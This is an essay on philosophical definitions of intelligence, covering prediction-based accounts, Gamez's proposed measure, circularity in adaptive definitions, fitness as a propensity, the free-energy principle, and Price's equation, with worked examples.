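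The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that evolution does not favour complexity as such. In his view, bacteria are still the dominant form of life, and more complex creatures arose by random drift. In the model, however, selection can favour complex predictors, though only where the benefits of prediction outweigh the burden of the structures it needs.

These arguments help explain why some animals have the brains they do, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is accurate prediction. A lion also needs strong legs to eat, and nobody identifies intelligence with leg strength. Tjøstheim and Stephens need the further claim that the animals we would call more intelligent predict better.

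### Carrying a prediction into a new context

As part of their evidence for this, Tjøstheim and Stephens cite a comparison of urban and rural finches that Audet, Ducatez and Lefebvre published in 2016. They report that the urban finches did better at problem solving and at reversal learning, in which an animal learns a rule that leads to a reward and then has to drop it when the experimenters change the rule. Towns are noisier than the countryside and change faster, because people replace buildings and refurbish whole areas. Tjøstheim and Stephens infer that both groups are intelligent because both predict their own surroundings well, but that the urban birds have more general intelligence because their predictive skills depend less on one context.

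The comparison fits the theory but hardly tests it against the alternatives. Success in these tasks is at best indirect evidence about the birds' predictions. A defender of the adaptation definition could cite the same result, because reversal learning is a clear case of individual adaptation. The comparison also doesn't show that town life made the birds flexible, since flexible birds may have been more likely to settle in towns.

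According to Poth and colleagues, Tjøstheim and Stephens describe general intelligence as the capacity to recognise a pattern apart from its original setting and use it to predict accurately elsewhere, together with the ability to transform and compare things in the mind. Brains tend to store what they learn along with the setting in which they learned it, so an animal has to separate a pattern from its setting to use it elsewhere. A New Caledonian crow can learn that food is often out of reach in a narrow space and that a tool will get it out. This pattern applies to both grubs in a tree and scraps in a rubbish bin, but it doesn't include how deep the food is or how long the tool should be.

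Tjøstheim and Stephens hold that generality reduces precision. They think that generality often helps animals anyway, because a rough prediction is better than a random guess and wrong guesses use up energy. Animals that run out of food in one place and have to move to another would benefit most.

An animal can save even more energy by trying out actions in its mind. Poth and colleagues describe experiments in which a rat must turn left or right in a Y-shaped maze to find a reward. At first it explores both arms. Once it has learned the layout, it begins to pause at the fork, and neurons in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, become active as if the rat were moving ahead. Neuroscientists call this vicarious trial and error. These experiments are better evidence for the theory than the finches, because the researchers recorded something like the prediction itself.

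Portia is a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. Its brain would fit on the head of a pin, yet it enters other spiders' webs and plucks the threads in rhythms that keep the owner calm, adjusting the rhythm to the individual. In one experiment, Portia had to leave a high point from which it could see a lure, then choose between two paths once the lure was out of sight. The experimenters tested each spider once, with no practice, and almost all chose correctly. Tjøstheim and Stephens credit Portia with a lot of intelligence for a spider but little general intelligence, because there is little sign that it learns and applies what it has learned to other situations.

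This lets Tjøstheim and Stephens separate how much intelligence a creature has from how general that intelligence is. Portia finds a rhythm for plucking webs by trial and error, trying several and keeping whichever works. They elsewhere contrast trial and error with prediction, so the detour experiment supports their reading of the spider much better than its famous web-plucking does.

Human intelligence tests also pose a difficulty for Tjøstheim and Stephens, because people who react faster in simple tasks tend to get higher scores, though speed does not in itself make a prediction more accurate. They answer that faster processing helps people to learn patterns sooner and to finish forming a prediction before the effort becomes too great. It is plausible that speed causes good prediction in this way, but both could equally be effects of some more general ability. Tjøstheim and Stephens concede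 that prediction leaves out some things that contribute to intelligent action, such as self-control, motivation and practical skill.

### From prediction to control

Tjøstheim and Stephens revised the theory in 2025 with Nina Poth, a philosopher at Radboud University. They now describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, which an organism achieves by predicting accurately. An animal looking for food has to predict where and when the food will appear, then move quickly enough to get there before a competitor. Even a detailed prediction is useless if it comes too late, and a slightly wrong one may waste energy the animal needs.

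Poth and colleagues draw on work by Pezzulo and Sims, who distinguish two ways of using predictions. An organism can compare its predictions with what it senses now and correct them. If it has a sufficiently deep model, it can also choose between actions by predicting what it would sense after each one. This takes more machinery but lets the organism prepare for future events.

The revision adds a step called re-concretisation, in which an organism turns an abstract pattern back into a concrete action. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction*, a short 2025 conference paper, describes this as recognising a familiar goal in a new setting and then finding a particular way to reach it. A crow that hides food under leaves in a forest has to use something else beside a river. It may also have to reconsider the goal, since hiding food from thieves matters less in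 summer, when food is plentiful. A trained ballet dancer who takes up salsa can use a bodily sense of balance and timing to fill in what the general rules leave out. Poth and colleagues judged in 2025 that the language models of that time abstracted well but filled in such details poorly. That judgement rested partly on the visual puzzles then in use and may not hold for later models.

Poth and colleagues treat intelligence as a relation between an agent's predictions and its environment, because they take accuracy to depend on what an organism needs to do in its surroundings. This partly answers Chen's objection, in which two people predict rain equally well but the one who doesn't take an umbrella gets wet and so has less control.

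A drawback of this account is that it brings the prediction definition much closer to the adaptation definition. Poth and colleagues explain that an organism is well adapted to an environment if it is likely to survive and reproduce there, and they extend this to machines by analogy, as a likelihood of persisting and passing on information. Their account then also has to explain why survival should be the standard of intelligence. It also covers very simple behaviour. They use the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's example of a tick that waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off, and then lets go. They say that the tick predicts the presence of blood. One could equally say that evolution has given the tick a trigger that usually works, and that the tick itself predicts nothing.

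### Adding up accurate predictions

If intelligence is accurate prediction, one could try to measure it by adding up an agent's accurate predictions. Gamez prefers this to Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up the rewards an agent earns by reaching goals in many environments. He imagines two agents that both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it. A measure based on rewards would rate the strong agent as more intelligent, although both understand the problem equally well. He also notes that people find drinking beer and watching television very rewarding, though neither takes much intelligence.

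Gamez (2025), in *P*, proposes a measure that he hopes will place humans, animals and AI systems on one ratio scale, on which it makes sense to call one agent twice as intelligent as another. He adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment, and adjusts the total for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment the agent perceives.

The version that Gamez published in 2021 shows how such a calculation can work. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible values of a future state, and Gamez compares them with the probabilities that actually occur. He uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and gives the agent a score of 1 − H. For probabilities p and q of each value, this distance is

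H = √(1 − Σ √(p × q))

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to a reading of 35 and 0.3 to a reading of 37, and the reading is always 35. Then H = √(1 − √0.7), which is about 0.40, so the prediction scores about 0.60. Gamez adds such scores over all the states the agent can distinguish.

An agent could get a high total by repeatedly predicting something trivial, so Gamez also adjusts for the complexity of the predictions. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, but there is no general method for calculating it. He uses compression instead. If a computer can compress 1,000 characters of predictions to 100, he multiplies the total by 0.1. He also adjusts for similarity between environments, so an agent that scores 100 in each of two almost identical mazes gets about 100 in all, rather than the nearly 200 it would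 get if the two environments were very different.

In two experiments for the 2025 paper, Gamez applied the measure to an agent in a virtual maze and to an agent that predicts time-series data (values recorded one after another). He concluded that the calculation was feasible in both cases. In the 2021 maze, the agent could sense what was in its own square and in the squares ahead and to either side, and it could turn or jump forward. With learning switched off, the program tried every possible move from every square to find out what the agent would sense. Gamez then switched learning on and scored the agent's predictions against these results as it explored.

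Both experiments in the 2025 paper tested whether the measure is practical. Showing that it ranks agents correctly is harder, because that would require an independent way to tell which agents are more intelligent. Gamez raises this problem for animal intelligence tests, whose results we cannot check against university degrees.

The 2021 version also has two scores, one for each meaning of "lower prediction error". Crystallised intelligence is the accumulated score, and fluid intelligence is the rate at which that score is changing. The neighbour who has walked the same route for years would have a high crystallised score for it, while the student still learning it could have the higher fluid score. But psychologists usually use "fluid intelligence" to mean the ability to solve new problems, whether or not a person is using that ability. On Gamez's definition, a brilliant person who has learned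 everything about her surroundings has a fluid intelligence of zero there until she meets something new.

### Whose world should the predictions match?

Gamez argues that different agents do not perceive the same world, which complicates checking their predictions against it. He imagines a small robot, a dog and a human in one room. The robot has only distance sensors, so it perceives the room as a flat pattern of distances at its own height. The dog has limited colour vision but perceives the room's smells in three dimensions. The human sees many more colours and recognises one patch on the wall as a map. It would be unfair to mark the human down for failing to predict smells, or the dog for failing to predict colours it can't see.

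Gamez scores each agent within its umwelt, von Uexküll's word for the world as an animal perceives it, so he compares the agent's predictions with its own future internal states. He still expects agents with more senses and richer models to score higher, because fewer unseen events will disturb them. For example, a human and a dog can follow a ball bouncing around a room and predict its path. To a robot whose sensors detect objects at only one height, the ball keeps appearing and disappearing, so its movements are very hard to predict.

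Poth and colleagues object that Gamez's account ignores the demands that living things face, since an organism that predicts badly may starve and a computer program will not. Gamez could accept this difference but deny that it matters, because he wants to measure how well an agent predicts, whatever the consequences of its mistakes.

A more serious problem is that an agent may score well by predicting its own internal states. Gamez describes a system that creates many variables, increases each by 1 at every step, and correctly predicts their values. The adjustment for complexity would give each variable little credit, but the system could predict them in every possible environment, so its overall score might still be large. He suggests counting internal states only to the extent that they are connected with the outside world. An agent can also score by guessing at random. In the earlier example,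 an agent that gave each of the two readings a probability of 0.5 would still score 0.46. Gamez proposes subtracting the score of a random guesser, which would give some agents negative intelligence.

Gamez also admits that someone has to choose what counts as the agent's internal states. In a brain, these could be the activity of single neurons or groups of neurons, or blood flow, and different choices could give different scores. He thinks an estimate based on a reasonable choice might be acceptable for many purposes. It may be good enough for comparing two versions of the same maze agent. But if someone used the measure to claim that a person is ten times as intelligent as a dog, the figure would depend partly on which brain events they had chosen to count.

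## Is it circular to define intelligence by adaptive success?

Suppose someone asks why a fox did well after loggers cleared its wood, and a friend replies that the fox was intelligent. If "intelligent" means "adapts successfully", the friend has said that the fox adapted successfully because it adapts successfully, which sounds like an explanation but adds no information.

Defining intelligence as successful adaptation isn't circular. A circular definition relies on the word it is supposed to define, a fault that Chen thinks exact wording helps to prevent. This definition doesn't, because someone who had never heard of intelligence could check whether the fox was alive and well fed. But intelligence defined this way can't explain the success that defines it. Similarly, "a bachelor is an unmarried man" is a good definition, but being a bachelor doesn't explain why Tom is unmarried.

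The charge of circularity therefore matters only to people who want intelligence to explain something, as most theorists do. Sternberg, for example, argues that because intelligence is adaptive by definition, it could not be fatal to every advanced species. If the definition alone settles the matter, his argument gives us no reason to expect clever species to last, only a reason not to call them intelligent if they die out.

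### Survival of the fittest

Darwin's critics made the same complaint about the phrase "survival of the fittest". If the fittest organisms are those that survive and leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that the survivors survive. *Much Ado About 'N'othing*, an article on the philosophy of fitness, presents the problem as an argument. According to the theory of natural selection, differences in fitness cause evolutionary outcomes. But fitness is a reproductive outcome, so outcomes would have to cause themselves.

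Philosophers usually answer that fitness is an organism's disposition to survive and reproduce, not the outcome. Robert Brandon proposed this view, called the propensity interpretation, in 1978, as did Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979. An organism can be fit even if it dies without offspring, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. In a well-known example, lightning kills one of two identical twins, and the other has several children. If fitness is the number of children, the survivor was fitter, but on the propensity interpretation the twins were equally fit and differed only in luck.

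Brandon measured the disposition by the expected number of offspring. Suppose a wildebeest has a 0.3 probability of having no offspring, 0.2 of having one, 0.3 of having two and 0.2 of having three. Its fitness is

(0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4

A wildebeest's expected number of calves can be a fraction, such as 1.4, so it is not a count of the calves the animal had. A biologist could estimate it from similar animals and then check whether animals with higher estimates leave more calves.

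One objection to the propensity interpretation, raised in *Fitness as a function*, is that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving, and at best points to an explanation. To explain why sugar dissolves, we have to describe how water molecules pull sugar molecules out of the crystal. Even if fitness is a disposition, "fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring" remains close to true by definition. But Darwin's theory also includes the claims that animals differ, that a particular difference such as a thicker coat helps in a particular climate, and that offspring inherit it. Any of these claims could have been false.

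Philosophers also disagree about how to measure the disposition. Suppose every type A organism has two offspring, while type B organisms all have one in some generations and all have three in others, with equal probability. The expected number of offspring is two for both types. Starting from a single organism, type A grows to 1,024 after ten generations, but type B reaches only 243 if its good and bad generations alternate. Some philosophers concluded in the late 1980s that variation in the number of offspring lowers fitness. *Much Ado About 'N'othing* instead argues that they used the wrong average. When a population grows by multiplication, the appropriate average is the geometric mean, which is 2 for type A and √(1 × 3), or about 1.73, for type B.

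The dispute matters because the biologist John Gillespie's work on variation also seemed to show that an organism's fitness depends on the size of its population. Some philosophers, called statisticalists, took this to support their view that fitness summarises the results of evolution and doesn't cause them. *Much Ado About 'N'othing* rejects the argument from population size, but if the statisticalists are right on other grounds, calling fitness a disposition does not make it a cause.

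### Does the same answer work for intelligence?

One could define intelligence as a disposition to adapt successfully. Suppose twins each have a 0.8 chance of coping with any new difficulty, and each faces five. They are equally intelligent on this definition, but they will cope with different numbers of difficulties about two times in three. If we scored only the results, we would usually call one of them more intelligent.

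"She coped because she was intelligent" now has some content. It implies that she was not just lucky and would probably cope with other difficulties too. An employer could act on this claim, and it could turn out to be false. To this extent the propensity answer works as well for intelligence as for fitness.

It has the same weakness, however. When we call sugar soluble, we at least know to look at its chemistry. A disposition to do well could come from strong legs, rich parents or resistance to malaria, and "She has a disposition to cope" doesn't indicate which. Colvin's definition is more informative because it equates intelligence with the capacity to learn. If the fox did well because it learned where the new owners kept their chickens, we have the beginnings of a real explanation.

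A theorist must also specify the difficulties in advance. The Yup'ik children Sternberg described would have a high chance of coping on the winter tundra, but their teachers might have a higher chance than the children in an examination hall. If the theorist chooses the difficulties after seeing where someone thrives, everyone who thrives anywhere will count as intelligent, and calling them intelligent will again not explain why they thrive.

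### Intelligence as what the tests test

Boring's definition in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), that "intelligence is what the tests test", has an even worse reputation for circularity. On this definition, saying that a boy scores well because he is intelligent just means that he scores well because he has the capacity to score well. The definition also seems to leave us no way to ask whether the tests measure intelligence correctly.

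The journalist Walter Lippmann had made a related criticism the year before. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (Lippmann, 1922), he warned readers not to think of an intelligence test as being like a ruler or a pair of scales. People had learned to isolate length and weight in anything, whether soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, so they could check a ruler against other ways of establishing length. It was not clear what they could check an intelligence test against.

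Boring wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence", and he expected further observation to extend his definition. He began with testers' observations that people differ widely in their scores, can't change them much by trying again, and keep roughly the same order when they take another test. None of this follows from the definition. People could have ranked in a completely different order on each test, and then there would have been no single capacity to call intelligence.

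Boring proposed extending the definition by correlating test scores with other things. He suggested that a capacity with a 60 percent correlation with test scores could be considered roughly 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent some special ability. The 60 percent figure is too high, because the share of variation two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, which here is 0.6² = 0.36, or 36 percent. But his general approach was sound. He refused to call an animal's success in a maze a sign of intelligence until someone had found the correlation, and he said that only correlations between parents and children could show whether intelligence was inherited.

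Boring also discussed competent army surgeons who had low intelligence test scores. He compared intelligence to power and a special ability to a machine that uses the power, and he took the surgeons' scores to mean that they had acquired their skill relatively late. On his definition, a person can be successful without being very intelligent. If we instead define intelligence as successful adaptation and judge it by results, the surgeons' careers prove that they were intelligent, and we can no longer ask how much intelligence contributed to their success.

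Boring's definition is therefore better than the adaptive one for explaining success. A tester can record a child's score at eleven, compare it with what the child achieves at thirty, and may find that the score was a poor predictor. A correlation between the two would mean less if the test's designers had kept only questions that successful people tended to get right, because they would have built part of the correlation into the test.

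The adaptive definition gives a better reason than Boring's for choosing one test over another. Boring's definition assumes we already know which tests are intelligence tests, so it can't explain why they include arithmetic but not sled driving. The adaptive theorist can answer that a good test samples the problems people have to solve in their surroundings. We can use adaptation to choose the tests and use the scores to predict success, provided we choose the tests first.

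### Can the free-energy principle fail?

Friston's free-energy principle raises the problem on a larger scale. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, presents its core idea as the claim that if a system maintains its structure over time, we can model it as if it minimised free energy. A cup on a shelf maintains its structure for years. If that is enough, the cup, a bacterium and a chess champion all minimise free energy, so minimising it cannot be what makes the champion intelligent.

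Friston and Stephan suggested in 2007 that organisms differ from other self-organising things, such as snowflakes, because they act to avoid dangerous conditions. A snowflake melts when the air warms, while a lizard moves into the shade. This distinction would exclude the cup but still put bacteria and chess champions in the same class.

In a 2012 dialogue with Friston and Clark, the computer scientist Chris Thornton pointed out that how surprising something is depends on the model the agent uses to assign probabilities. He imagined four camera robots filming a football match when a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot treats the blob as an unlikely object, moves around for a sharper view, and crashes into a barrier. Another expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third finds plain patches of colour improbable and explores the stadium until it comes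 across a tartan flag. The fourth realises there is an elephant on the pitch and flees. Each robot reduces surprise by the standard of its own model, so if we can choose a robot's model after seeing what it does, any behaviour will count as reducing surprise.

Friston answered that for a given environment only one of the possible robots would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objected that someone must first decide what job the robots have to do and over what period to take the average. Friston said that the job is to minimise free energy over time, and things that do so for longer exist for longer. Clark then asked how this could identify the best of the many creatures in a wood, since they all stay alive for a while.

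Friston accepted part of the charge. He said that "the tautology here is deliberate" and compared it to fitness: I am here because I am fit, and I am fit because I am here. This comparison does not help him much, because Mills and Beatty proposed the propensity interpretation to get rid of that idea of fitness. Friston also argued that the principle goes beyond the truism that things that last avoid the states that would destroy them. In his view, it explains how they do so and why animals perceive, because an organism can lower its free energy only by some kind of inference about the causes of its sensations. But if a cup also lowers its free energy, then either the cup perceives or this "inference" is much less than perception.

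Friston's main defence is that a principle is different from a theory. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes a principle as a set of consistent statements within a mathematical system, which no observation can refute. A theory connects such statements with things we can observe, and it is false if it predicts the wrong things. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and say that it describes what things must do, given that they exist. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't by itself tell you how to throw a ball but can be used to calculate the path of a particular ball. Similarly, a researcher can use the free energy principle to build a specific model of an animal or person, and that model can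 be wrong.

Critics and some sympathisers doubt the comparison with physics. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), physicists who apply the principle of least action claim that real physical systems follow the paths the mathematics picks out, which could be false. A closer parallel is Noether's theorem, a proof that symmetries correspond to conservation laws. For example, energy is conserved if the laws of physics are the same at all times. The theorem holds whether or not our world has the symmetry. Friston and colleagues concede in a footnote that Noether's theorem may be the better analogy.

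In *Forced Friends*, Radomski and Dołęga (2024) challenge the claim that the free-energy principle is equivalent to the principle of least action, also called Hamilton's principle. Hamilton's principle applies to systems whose total energy stays constant, but organisms constantly take in and lose energy. The free-energy principle therefore can't both be equivalent to Hamilton's principle and apply to organisms. Radomski and Dołęga accept that the two principles have a similar mathematical form, but this similarity doesn't give the free-energy principle the standing in biology that Hamilton's principle has in physics.

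*On Bayesian mechanics*, a sympathetic account from 2023, acknowledges that supporters of the principle first presented it as a theory, including as a "unified brain theory", and later more as a framework for building models. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, complains that supporters retreat to metaphor or abstraction when critics ask about mechanisms, and return to mechanisms when critics call the theory a metaphor. He adds that researchers often choose an animal's supposed prior expectations to fit behaviour they have already observed, much as Thornton's observer could choose a model to suit each robot.

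Calling the principle unfalsifiable is not enough to dismiss it. *The Problems with Prediction* notes that many philosophers no longer regard falsifiability as necessary for a scientific explanation, and that natural selection has a similar definitional element but describes a real causal process. It also reports a more serious objection from the philosopher Colin Klein, who argues that a tautology may give us reason to believe that something happens but cannot explain why. On his view, the principle is at best an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, that may suggest testable hypotheses.

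The defence that a principle differs from a theory is therefore reasonable, but it also limits what the principle can explain. If supporters can blame a model for its failure and keep the principle, they should not give the principle all the credit when a model succeeds. In particular, the principle can't show that an animal succeeded because it minimised free energy, since by the principle's standard every surviving animal does so.

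Particular models of prediction can be tested separately from an organism's success. *The Problems with Prediction* describes a proposal about cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise by day and take up nitrogen by night because the two processes interfere chemically. On this proposal, the bacterium's internal clock serves as its prediction of when there will be light. If it photosynthesises when the clock indicates night, phosphate builds up and alters a protein that resets the clock, so phosphate signals the prediction error. If biologists had found that phosphate had no effect on the clock, the proposal would have been wrong, even though the bacteria were thriving.

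*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) applies a similar distinction to the whole field. It identifies generality as the main criticism of the free-energy principle, but it describes active inference as a falsifiable account of the processes in organisms and cites recent attempts to test it against rival theories. In 2012, Friston said he would look for a better model if there were no plausible accounts "in a few years time" of how neurons produce perception, memory, planning and other abilities by minimising free energy alone. He set no exact date, but an organism's survival alone could not have met this requirement.

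### Scoring the outcome and scoring the pursuit

The cyanobacterium example suggests that one way to avoid circularity is to name a process that could occur without producing success. Poth and colleagues do this by saying that organisms achieve adaptive control by predicting accurately. A gazelle might predict a lion's movements perfectly and still be too slow to escape, so "it escaped because it predicted the lion's movements" is a real explanation. But Poth and colleagues also tie accuracy to the organism's needs. If a researcher judged a prediction's accuracy by whether the animal benefited from it, the explanation would be circular again.

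Another way to avoid circularity is to fix the adaptive standard before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose researchers test how quickly some wild birds abandon a rule that no longer leads to food, then release them and count how many survive the winter. The claim that the birds that relearned fastest were the most likely to survive could easily be false. If it is true, the researchers can then ask whether those birds survived because they found new sources of food sooner. But if the researchers judged adaptation by counting survivors in spring, "the birds that adapted best survived" would be true by definition. Sternberg and colleagues' plan to have experts grade answers about climate change also avoids circularity, because the grades would not depend on whether the world had followed the advice or whether it had worked.

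In his newsletter Beautiful Minds, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman rejects the saying, which he attributes to Naval, that the only real test of intelligence is whether you get what you want out of life. He defines what he calls personal intelligence as the interplay of ability and engagement in pursuit of personal goals over time. A brilliant pursuit that fails still counts, because, he writes, "I am not scoring the outcome, I am scoring the pursuit". In support he cites William James, who considered the choice of means to future ends the mark of mind and gave the example of Romeo finding other ways to reach Juliet.

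Kaufman's approach handles the twins better, because being killed by lightning does not make a twin's plans any less intelligent. It also lets us explain someone's success by saying that she pursued her goal well, which could be false if she was merely lucky. Kaufman is less clear about what makes a pursuit good. He mentions goals that suit the person, harmonious engagement, talent that meets a fitting passion, and the ability to move towards self-actualisation, or becoming all that one can become. Movement towards a goal is partly an outcome, and a talented person in prison may not be able to move very far.

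A more exact standard would be how likely an action was to succeed, given what the person could have known when she chose it. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a drug that cures nine people in ten, and the patient dies, while another gives the same kind of patient a drug that cures one in ten, and the patient recovers. If both could have looked up the figures, the first chose better. This standard still depends on success, but on the success rate among earlier patients, so it can help explain later patients' results without assuming them.

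## Can intelligence be separated from fitness?

Even a non-circular definition can pick out the wrong thing. If intelligence were the same as adaptive success, nothing could have one without the other, so critics have looked for organisms that adapt without intelligence and for intelligence that brings no adaptive gain. Biological fitness is the strictest measure of adaptive success.

### Adaptation without intelligence

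Gignac and Szodorai give the example of human skin, which tans in response to the sun. The tan protects the skin, but tanning involves no thought. This is a stronger objection than Chen's tardigrades, which apply only to the evolutionary sense of adaptation. A tan develops within one person's lifetime and helps that person cope with the sun, so it is an individual adaptation. Anyone who defines intelligence as individual adaptation, without saying what kind, has to count a good tan as a sign of intelligence. Colvin's definition requires a capacity to learn, which excludes tanning.

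Gignac and Szodorai's other example is bird migration, which is a successful adaptation but partly instinctive. If a storm blew two migrating birds off course, one might keep to its inherited compass direction and end up over open sea, while the other might notice an unfamiliar coastline and turn. In a calm year both would have arrived at the same place, and we could not have told from their arrival which one could adjust its course.

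A defender might say that intelligence requires success at many tasks in many environments. Chen replies that viruses with several host species would also pass that test. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam add that a virus stopped most human travel in 2020 without any notion of what humans are. They also note that grasses have spread across very different environments without planning anything. They regard every living species as our equal in the "success game" because it still exists.

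Desmond and Haslam also describe California ground squirrels, which chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies to disguise their scent. People find this clever, but they find it stupid when the same squirrels freeze in front of cars, although freezing helps them escape their natural predators, which are sensitive to movement. Both habits usually keep the animals alive. Desmond and Haslam conclude that the intelligence is something we attribute to animals whenever an outcome surprises us. Surprise probably explains many of our mistakes about animals, but a squirrel that learned to run from cars would differ from one that kept freezing, whether or not anyone was surprised.

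### Intelligence without adaptive gain

Chen asks why, if intelligence is adaptation, people sometimes consider self-sacrifice intelligent. For example, an engineer in a flooding mine might work out that closing one valve will save her crew but drown her. Her reasoning is excellent, but acting on it ends her life and any chance of having children.

Biologists can explain some self-sacrifice as adaptive. In biology, altruism means giving up some or all of one's own reproductive success to improve that of others. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) describes two accounts of how it can spread. On the kin selection account, altruism can spread if it benefits relatives enough, because they tend to carry copies of the same genes. On the group selection account, it can spread if it benefits the group enough. Gardner explains that these are two ways of describing the same process. By the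 kin selection account, a woman who dies to save three brothers from drowning may pass on more copies of her genes than if she had let them die, because each brother shares on average half of the genes in which people differ, and 3 × ½ is more than 1.

The engineer is a better counterexample if her crew are strangers. Even then, her intelligence doesn't depend on the sacrifice. She would have reasoned just as well if the valve had been safe to reach, but her fitness would have been much higher.

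A couple who decide never to have children have a fitness close to zero, even on the propensity view, because their childlessness is not due to chance. Yet they may need a lot of foresight to carry out the decision, for example in planning for an old age without children to help them. If adaptation is measured by fitness, they count as less intelligent under the adaptation definition than neighbours who had five children without planning any of them. A defender of the definition can answer that the couple have adapted well to their society as individuals. That is reasonable, but success then means living as they wish, and intelligence is no longer tied to fitness.

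Intelligence can also lower an animal's fitness. Hoffmann (2023) writes in *Fighting human hubris* that intelligence correlates "only superficially (and perhaps even negatively)" with most measures of evolutionary success. He quotes the psychologist John Staddon, who reasoned that a small, short-lived animal has no room for complex neural equipment and little time to use what it learns.

Suppose an insect with fixed habits collects 4 units of food a day from birth. An insect that learns collects only 2 units a day for its first five days, while it explores, and 6 a day after that. If both live eight days, the insect with fixed habits collects 32 units and the learner 10 + 18 = 28. If both live thirty days, the totals are 120 and 160. The learner collects more food only if they live more than ten days, but it is equally good at learning however long it lives.

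Hoffmann thinks Staddon overemphasized lifespan. Octopuses usually live for less than five years, but they can learn to navigate simple mazes and unscrew jars to get the food inside. This shows that a short life doesn't rule out learning, but it doesn't show that learning is always an advantage.

Hoffmann still accepts that the ability to adapt to the environment is crucial to intelligence. The two views are consistent if he means individual adaptation, because an animal can be good at adjusting its behaviour and still belong to a species that does badly.

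### When the fitter type scores lower

An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes it possible to state the separation exactly. Price had worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory in London. His equation gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. In its simple form, it is

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

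where z is the value of the trait, w is fitness, measured here as the expected number of offspring, and w̄ is mean fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if organisms with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. To calculate it, we take the mean of w × z and subtract the mean of w times the mean of z.

Imagine a population with two equally common types, and a test of problem solving. Solvers score 8 and leave 1.5 offspring each, while non-solvers score 2 and leave 2.5. The mean score is 5 and the mean number of offspring is 2. The covariance is

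(0.5 × 1.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2.5 × 2) − (2 × 5) = 8.5 − 10 = −1.5

and the change in the mean score is −1.5 / 2 = −0.75. If the offspring score the same as their parents, the mean falls from 5 to 4.25. We can check this by counting. A hundred solvers leave 150 offspring and a hundred non-solvers leave 250, so the mean score of the 400 offspring is (150 × 8 + 250 × 2) / 400 = 4.25.

The equation can also be applied with fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so by the identities in Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, selection alone can't lower mean fitness as long as each type keeps the same fitness. In the example, the variance of fitness is 0.25, so selection raises mean fitness by 0.25 / 2 = 0.125, from 2 to 2.125. It lowers the mean score in the same generation, so the score cannot be fitness.

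Someone who equates intelligence with fitness could reply that the test doesn't measure intelligence, and that the non-solvers are more intelligent because they leave more offspring. The arithmetic can't refute this, because the disagreement is about which quantity the word "intelligence" names. But suppose the whole population moves to a place where solvers leave 2.5 offspring and non-solvers 1.5. The mean score would rise to 5.75. On this view, the move would also make the solvers the more intelligent type, even though they had gained no new abilities.

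The example of solvers and non-solvers is invented, and the equation does not require intelligence to lower fitness. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) explains that the trait can be anything, from eye colour to mating behaviour, and that its association with fitness can be positive, negative or absent. Price (1970) suggested applying the equation to students whose chance of passing a course varies with IQ. If half the students have an IQ of 120 and a 0.9 chance of passing, and the other half have an IQ of 100 and a 0.6 chance, the mean IQ is 110 among those who enrol and 112 among those who pass. Passing stands for fitness here, and it is correlated with intelligence because of what the course requires.

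The simple form of the equation also omits a second term, for differences between parents and their offspring. If schooling raised every child's score by 1 above its parents', the mean score in the first example would be 5.25, higher than the parents' mean of 5, even though selection still favoured the non-solvers. A rise in test scores over generations is therefore not evidence that intelligence increases fitness.

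Some critics call Price's equation an empty tautology. Van Veelen and his colleagues compare it to the footballer's advice that, to win, you should score more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but values it as a general definition of selection. He points out that the footballer's advice is useful to a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. A definition is enough to show that the score and fitness are different quantities, but biologists have to study animals such as the octopus to find out how often the two diverge in nature.

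### Adaptation as a result of intelligence

Chen explains why adaptation and intelligence can each occur without the other by treating adaptation as a result of intelligence. We see a creature adapt and infer that it is intelligent, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. But a fever can have other causes, and an infection can occur without a fever. Similarly, a tan is an adaptation caused by something other than intelligence, and the engineer's intelligence did not lead to adaptation, as it usually would.

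Chen adds that theorists who define intelligence as adaptation overemphasise reactions to the present, because they judge success against the existing environment. A villager who builds a flood wall during a dry decade looks no better adapted than her neighbours until the river rises. Chen also objects that the definition doesn't explain why we consider abstract reasoning intelligent, or how a human would differ in intelligence from an AI system that adapted equally well.

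Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, take a similar view of a narrower proposal, that intelligence is adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. They call such adaptation "highly indicative of intelligence", but they think some very intelligent agents avoid these shortages with complex backup systems. They would give more weight in the definition to the difficulty of tasks and the ability to solve them.

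A doctor can test for an infection without looking at the fever it causes. Chen likewise needs a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention adaptation, and proposes accurate prediction together with the ability to benefit from it. But benefit is itself a kind of success, so the definition still includes part of the result it was meant to leave out. The engineer still qualifies because Chen requires only the ability to benefit, and she could have used the same predictions to escape.

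### Is simple life intelligent after all?

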